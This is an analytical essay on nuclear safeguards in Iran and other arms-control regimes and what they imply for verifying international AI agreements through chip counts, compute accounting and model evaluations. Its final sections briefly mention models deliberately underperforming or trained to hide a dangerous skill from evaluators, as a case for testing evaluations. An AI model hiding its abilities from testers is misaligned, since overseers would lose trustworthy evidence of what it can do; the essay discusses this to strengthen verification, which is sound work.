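Suppose a state must secretly obtain uranium, build an enrichment plant and run it, and experts estimate the chances of detecting these steps at 30, 20 and 40 per cent respectively. The chance of detecting at least one step is then 66 per cent. If the chance of detecting the plant's operation is really 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 50 per cent. Experts can base such estimates only on the few secret plants that have been discovered.

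A useful score would report the IAEA's chance of detecting work on the plausible path it is most likely to miss, rather than an average across paths. If the IAEA has a 90 per cent chance of detecting work on one path and a 20 per cent chance on another, the average is 55 per cent, but a government that knows where inspectors look will take the second path. The score should also show how much of each estimate comes from tests and how much from opinion.

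### Iran loses its inspectors

Iran began limiting inspections well before its war with Israel and the United States. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended IAEA access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. It also stopped following a rule that requires states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear plant. The IAEA says this rule still binds Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, largely because it had failed to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites.

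On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. It still does not know exactly where the new plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran had provided a design when it decided to build the plant, the agency would probably have known its location before the war.

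When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency inferred the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' past output. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. The number is slightly lower if some of the uranium is below 60 per cent. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* also reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons, by an IAEA measure, if Iran enriched it further.

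The IAEA aims to check such material once a month, but by 13 November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months. Before the strikes, inspectors were at Iranian nuclear sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

A late inspection is not necessarily serious if seals and cameras have worked throughout, but in Iran inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge for all declared material at the bombed facilities. The June 2025 figure is now only a starting point. Some of the uranium may still be in place, some may have been moved, and the strikes may have buried or scattered some of it.

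For a few months in late 2025, access seemed to be recovering. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA reported that by 12 November inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but not to any bombed site. On 20 November, the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its location, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

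In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran in a letter that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped again. Inspectors visited Bushehr in early June, but no other Iranian facility in that reporting period. Iran had been one of the 31 states whose declared material the IAEA could vouch for in its conclusions for 2024, but for 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

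On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, can each veto action by the council.

In Grossi's next report, dated 13 November, the January warning became a finding that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency also wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about the new plant at Isfahan, which diplomats believe is in the tunnel complex there, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

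### The dispute over access

Iran blames the attacks for the breakdown. In a statement before the board's meeting of November 2026, it argued that normal inspections are impossible while American and Israeli leaders threaten further strikes. It also objected that the United States, as a board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no solid guarantee it would not use the information to choose targets. Iran cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme as further evidence of the danger.

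The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the meeting on 19 November that inspectors have long been ready to return and face no technical obstacle. They accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi has promised to try to protect confidential information and suggested that Iran restore access gradually.

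Iran's fear about inspection data is reasonable for its uranium. The board asked for reports that include the uranium's location, and those reports go to all 35 board members, including a government that has bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The fear is less reasonable for undamaged facilities whose locations are well known, such as the Tehran research reactor, which inspectors visited in autumn 2025 without revealing a new target. The attacks also cannot be the reason for the 2021 restrictions or the unexplained particles, because both came before the attacks.

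The Western governments are right that Iran could improve matters by granting access. But if they want inspectors to find the uranium, they also have to address Iran's belief that finding it would help an attacker. Although the IAEA can limit which of its staff see sensitive information, it cannot promise that a member state will not bomb what inspectors find.

### Neither diverted nor safe

The IAEA has not concluded that Iran diverted the uranium. In introducing its Persian text of the November report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak notes that the report does not prove diversion but describes the agency as unable to give assurance. That finding also gives no reason to think the uranium is safely under rubble.

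How much a refusal to admit inspectors should raise suspicion depends on how likely an innocent government would be to refuse in the same position. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a state has diverted nuclear material, and thinks a guilty state would refuse inspectors 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal should raise the suspicion to about 51 per cent. If an innocent state that expected to be bombed would refuse 70 per cent of the time, the suspicion should rise only to about 13 per cent. An inspection with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion would reduce the initial 10 per cent suspicion to about 1 per cent if it found nothing.

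Iran's explanation, if true, makes its refusal less incriminating but doesn't provide the assurance that an inspection would. "Unable to verify" is neither proof of diversion, since there can be innocent reasons for refusing, nor a clean result, since no check took place.

Officials have filled part of the gap with informed guesses. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock had stayed near the Isfahan plant, and The Straits Times reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Even if that is right, up to about 240 kg, or nearly six significant quantities, could be elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the IAEA's June report gave much less detail about the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews. The report also left out other sites where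 the uranium might be, including Fordow and a tunnel near Natanz. A formal finding needs stronger evidence than an interview, but member states could better judge the guesses if the agency explained their basis.

To restore the account, inspectors will have to reconstruct it as they did in South Africa, but this time at bombed sites and with a government that has so far refused to say what happened to the material. They would have to find the containers, some of which may have burst, measure their contents and compare the total with the estimate from June 2025. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is one significant quantity, so inspectors could recover 90 per cent of the stock and still not know whether enough for a bomb was lost in the rubble or taken away.

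## Which features of nuclear verification other fields can copy

The IAEA can say how much uranium it has lost track of in Iran because inspectors had measured nearly all of it before the war. Few other inspectorates could say so precisely what they have lost track of. The IAEA's advantage comes from six conditions, which other fields meet only in part.

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are scarce and measurable. States' declarations of their stocks are detailed enough for measurements to contradict, as samples did in North Korea in 1992. Inspectors have a legal right to enter the plants, and the IAEA analyses samples in its own laboratories. The agency's threshold, called the significant quantity, defines how large a loss of material matters. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

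The power to act is the weakest of these conditions, even for nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that permanent members of the Security Council can block action against their allies. A state can also leave the NPT on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003.

### Germs, chemicals, explosions and missiles

| Condition | Nuclear safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban monitoring network | New START (expired) |
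|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something scarce to measure | Plutonium and enriched uranium | None, since germs multiply | Listed chemicals, many with ordinary uses | Shock waves and radioactive gas | Missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads |
| Declarations that evidence can contradict | Yes | Yearly reports that nobody checks | Yes | Not needed to detect a test | Yes |
| Rights of access | Routine inspections, wider under the Additional Protocol | None | Routine and challenge inspections | Sensors only, until the treaty takes effect | Up to 18 inspections a year, none after March 2020 |
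| Independent analysis | IAEA laboratories | None | Network of designated laboratories | Shared data that every member can analyse | Each side's own inspectors and satellites |
| Defined size of violation | Significant quantity | None | Any chemical weapon | Any nuclear explosion | Numerical limits |
| Body that can act | IAEA board, then Security Council | Security Council | Member states, then Security Council | None until the treaty takes effect | None beyond the two parties |

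The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role, and American and Russian scientists who then visited the city found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

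Inspectors with a right of access could have exposed the Sverdlovsk laboratory much sooner, but they could not have copied the IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material. A few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so a missing gram means little and a complete inventory soon goes out of date. Inspectors would have to judge a laboratory's purpose from its equipment and the way its staff worked. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

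Chemical weapons are closer to the nuclear case because the Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular substances and inspectors can weigh them. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks states' declarations, inspects declared sites, investigates alleged attacks and can carry out a challenge inspection at a member state's request. The OPCW planned about 200 inspections of commercial and other permitted chemical activities in each of 2024 and 2025.

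Syria shows how much these inspections can miss. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW confirmed as destroyed. Inspectors doubted that the declaration was complete, but they made little progress until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. By March 2026 they had visited more than 20 places in a year, interviewed former weapons experts and collected over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). OPCW (2026) reports that in January they visited a military base that held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. A search in May found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

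The 2013 declaration still mattered because, without it, a new government could have called the bombs a known stock awaiting destruction. But inspectors found the bombs only after a change of government, more than a decade later. Nuclear inspectors in South Africa also depended on a government that wanted to cooperate.

The test-ban network needs much less cooperation, because shock waves cross borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but its seismometers and other sensors already operate around the world. They detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. Six detections in six tests are fairly weak evidence on their own, because a network with a 61 per cent chance of detecting each test would detect all six one time in 20. North Korea also announced its tests, whereas a country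 trying to hide a test might muffle the explosion in a large underground cavity.

Earthquakes provide far more evidence about the network than nuclear tests do. Seismologists can compare its list of small earthquakes with the lists from denser local networks to see what share it missed. This lets them estimate the probability of detecting a given strength of shaking without waiting for another nuclear test. Few other fields have a harmless natural event that so closely resembles the violation they are trying to detect.

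### What New START's inspectors could see

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to *After New START* (2026). Satellites can count missile silos but can't see how many warheads a missile carries. An earlier treaty avoided this problem by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). New START limited the warheads themselves, so inspectors had to visit bases to check.

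A small random sample of missiles can reveal widespread cheating, as it can with cans of plutonium. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner declared, inspectors who examined ten missiles a year at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of these within three years.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States stopped sharing its own data in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the United States found Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing inspections and withholding information. Russia had promised to respect the treaty's central limits, and US officials said that it stayed below them until the treaty expired. Without inspections,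 this judgement was less certain for warheads than for silos.

New START had no independent inspectorate, so each side could respond to a breach only by changing its own behaviour. The American response put pressure on Russia but also gave it less information about American forces. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the two arsenals and no active negotiations on new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). RFE/RL's *New START* reports that later that month a US official denied that the two governments had informally agreed to keep to the old limits.

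### What an AI agreement would count

No treaty yet limits the capability of the AI systems a country may build. Most proposals for verifying such a treaty start with the chips used to train large models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that would check countries' AI rules, and an agreement to sell the most advanced chips only to countries that pass. This resembles the NPT, which offers states peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the main nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

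An agreement could count chips, the computing done on them, or training runs. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need 29 days. A count of chips therefore shows how quickly a country could complete such a run, but not whether it has done so. Counting training runs would track the danger more closely, but runs are easy to disguise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, into 58 smaller jobs to stay below a reporting limit.

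Computing use is harder to split in this way if inspectors count the total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But according to Ansari, no major jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme adapted from one that the IAEA uses. Companies would declare the large computing clusters they own and what they used them for, including the models, data and code. The plan covers only work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the chips did the declared work and that the resulting models follow the rules. They would also have to rule out large undeclared jobs in known data centres, and hidden data centres.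 The IAEA likewise distinguishes between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

Accounting for computing has the same difficulty as accounting for plutonium at a large plant. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and inspectors can estimate the work they did with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 1,000 chips' worth. If the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a secret job only if it uses at least about 3,300 chips. With a million chips and the same percentage error, the job would have to use about 33,000. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could achieve an error as small as 1 per cent when a developer is trying to fool them.

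### How the six layers check one another

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the cables could record a sample of the data passing between chips, and other sensors could measure how much electricity the chips use. The remaining layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

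Suppose a developer declares that a cluster spent three months running a harmless commercial service, when it was training a banned model. To hide this, the developer would first have to tamper with the chips' own records. The traffic between the chips would still look wrong, because training usually requires chips to exchange data in a different pattern than running a service does. If the developer fakes the traffic too, the electricity readings may not fit the declared work. Engineers who know what the cluster was doing might also tell an inspector, or contradict one another in interviews.

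Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work on computers they trust. If a developer invented 50 of the 1,000 segments in the record of a training run, rerunning 45 segments chosen at random would give a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one fake. But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct a false record that passes the rerun, so inspectors would need further tests to detect it.

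Extra layers of verification help only if they cover the route a cheating government would take. A government could avoid even very strong checks on known data centres by building a hidden one, just as it could build a secret enrichment plant. Baker and colleagues therefore judge the whole system by its least reliable check.

The layers may also fail together. A government that staffs a secret project with loyal people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. One flaw in a widely used chip could defeat the built-in records everywhere. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips that have insecure features could cost $120 billion, so they also propose external devices that inspectors could fit to existing chips.

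Most of this technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were generally the least developed. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Inspectors could visit data centres now, but a visit alone would reveal little about what the chips had been calculating.

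Ansari suggests that hardware should show when someone has interfered with it, as the IAEA's seals do, which is easier to achieve than making it tamper-proof. A government with a specialist laboratory can probably break into any chip it owns, but it would struggle to alter thousands without leaving traces.

A verification system must also protect secrets, because a company's models and training methods are worth stealing. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run their tests on a small cluster guarded by both sides, which would release little more than whether the model passed. A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both countries could retaliate against an attack, and Iran's refusal to reveal where its uranium is suggests that weaker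 states would be less willing to share such a list.

### A capability cannot be weighed

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what a model can do. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to argue that arms control depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can accept. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for detecting the harm an AI system might do, and they consider research into the inner workings of models too immature to provide one.

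Rost similarly objects that testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable, since a better prompt or more time might have led the model to succeed. He also argues that people judging a model's abilities need to be as capable as the model, whereas nuclear inspectors don't need to match what they inspect. He thinks a proposal that ignores this difference copies the IAEA's institutions without the measurements they depend on.

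Rost's first point is stronger than his second. A tester doesn't need to know how to break into a computer to see that a model has done so. Skill matters more when the model fails, because the tester must then judge whether it was incapable, poorly prompted or deliberately underperforming. A tester much less skilled than the model may not be able to tell.

Baker and colleagues largely accept the objection and limit their claim. Their methods would establish which models a developer trained, with what data and code, and whether it ran the required tests. They leave open whether those tests measure the danger. This division is reasonable, because even an excellent test is useless if inspectors don't know that a model exists. It also means that some agreements would be much easier to verify than others. Inspectors could use these methods to check a limit on training computation without judging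 any model's abilities, but to verify a rule that models must be safe, they would also need a trustworthy test.

Belfield replies that computing power is a useful proxy for capability because governments often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained it. The proxy becomes less useful as methods improve. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since the IAEA set its significant quantity, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations in three years would match a run of 10^26 today. A limit fixed at 10^26 would then allow models that would need up to eight times that much computation with today's methods. Lowering the limit each year would cover more and smaller companies, until inspectors could no longer watch them all.

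Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be less attractive if better algorithms or widely scattered training made large clusters unnecessary. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models. Baker and colleagues hope verification would give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build such models, but they do not expect it to hold back a given capability forever.

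### Warnings about the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons. Some researchers in the review doubt that any agency could monitor software as the IAEA monitors uranium.

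Even researchers who favour controlling chips see limits to the nuclear comparison, and Hatz describes two that Girish Sastry and his co-authors identified. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect than uranium. And once someone has released a trained model, other people can copy it, which has no nuclear parallel. Accounting for chips or computing time would not reveal the theft of a model, because copying it leaves the original in place, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves 8 kg missing.

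Hatz replies that comparing two different technologies can still be useful, because we learn something from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that any particular inspection method would work. She also cites an earlier study by Mauricio Baker, which argued that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. The chip-security problems that Baker and his colleagues described in 2025 show that much of that development remains to be done.

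### Lessons that do not need uranium

Software lacks the physical properties needed for a material balance, the dating of plutonium, the search for uranium particles, or a significant quantity that stays valid for decades. Chips have serial numbers and can be kept under seals and cameras, so inspectors could apply some of the IAEA's other physical methods to them. Those methods would show where the chips are and whether anyone has moved them.

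Other parts of nuclear verification would work for almost any declaration. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates a database of public information as one of the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts compare them with what each state has declared. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking a government or developer for access. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. She rates compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as low in feasibility because no international body has the power to demand them.

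Inspectors in any field can choose samples at random, state in advance how large a violation they are looking for, and estimate their chance of finding it. Where no natural events test their methods, as earthquakes test the monitoring of nuclear explosions, they can create test cases. Researchers could train an AI model to hide a particular dangerous skill, then give it to evaluators who don't know what the skill is. If the evaluators found the skill in six of 20 such models, their estimated chance of detecting skills hidden in that way would be 30 per cent. A model that had learned to hide its abilities by itself might be harder to catch. Governments would still have a number to improve, and would know how little reassurance to take from an evaluation that found nothing.

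An agreement can also make refusing access a violation, whatever the inspectors are looking for. The United States could establish that Russia had broken New START's inspection rules without knowing how many warheads Russia had deployed. Baker and colleagues suggest the same rule for AI, so that a government could respond without first proving what was happening inside a closed data centre.
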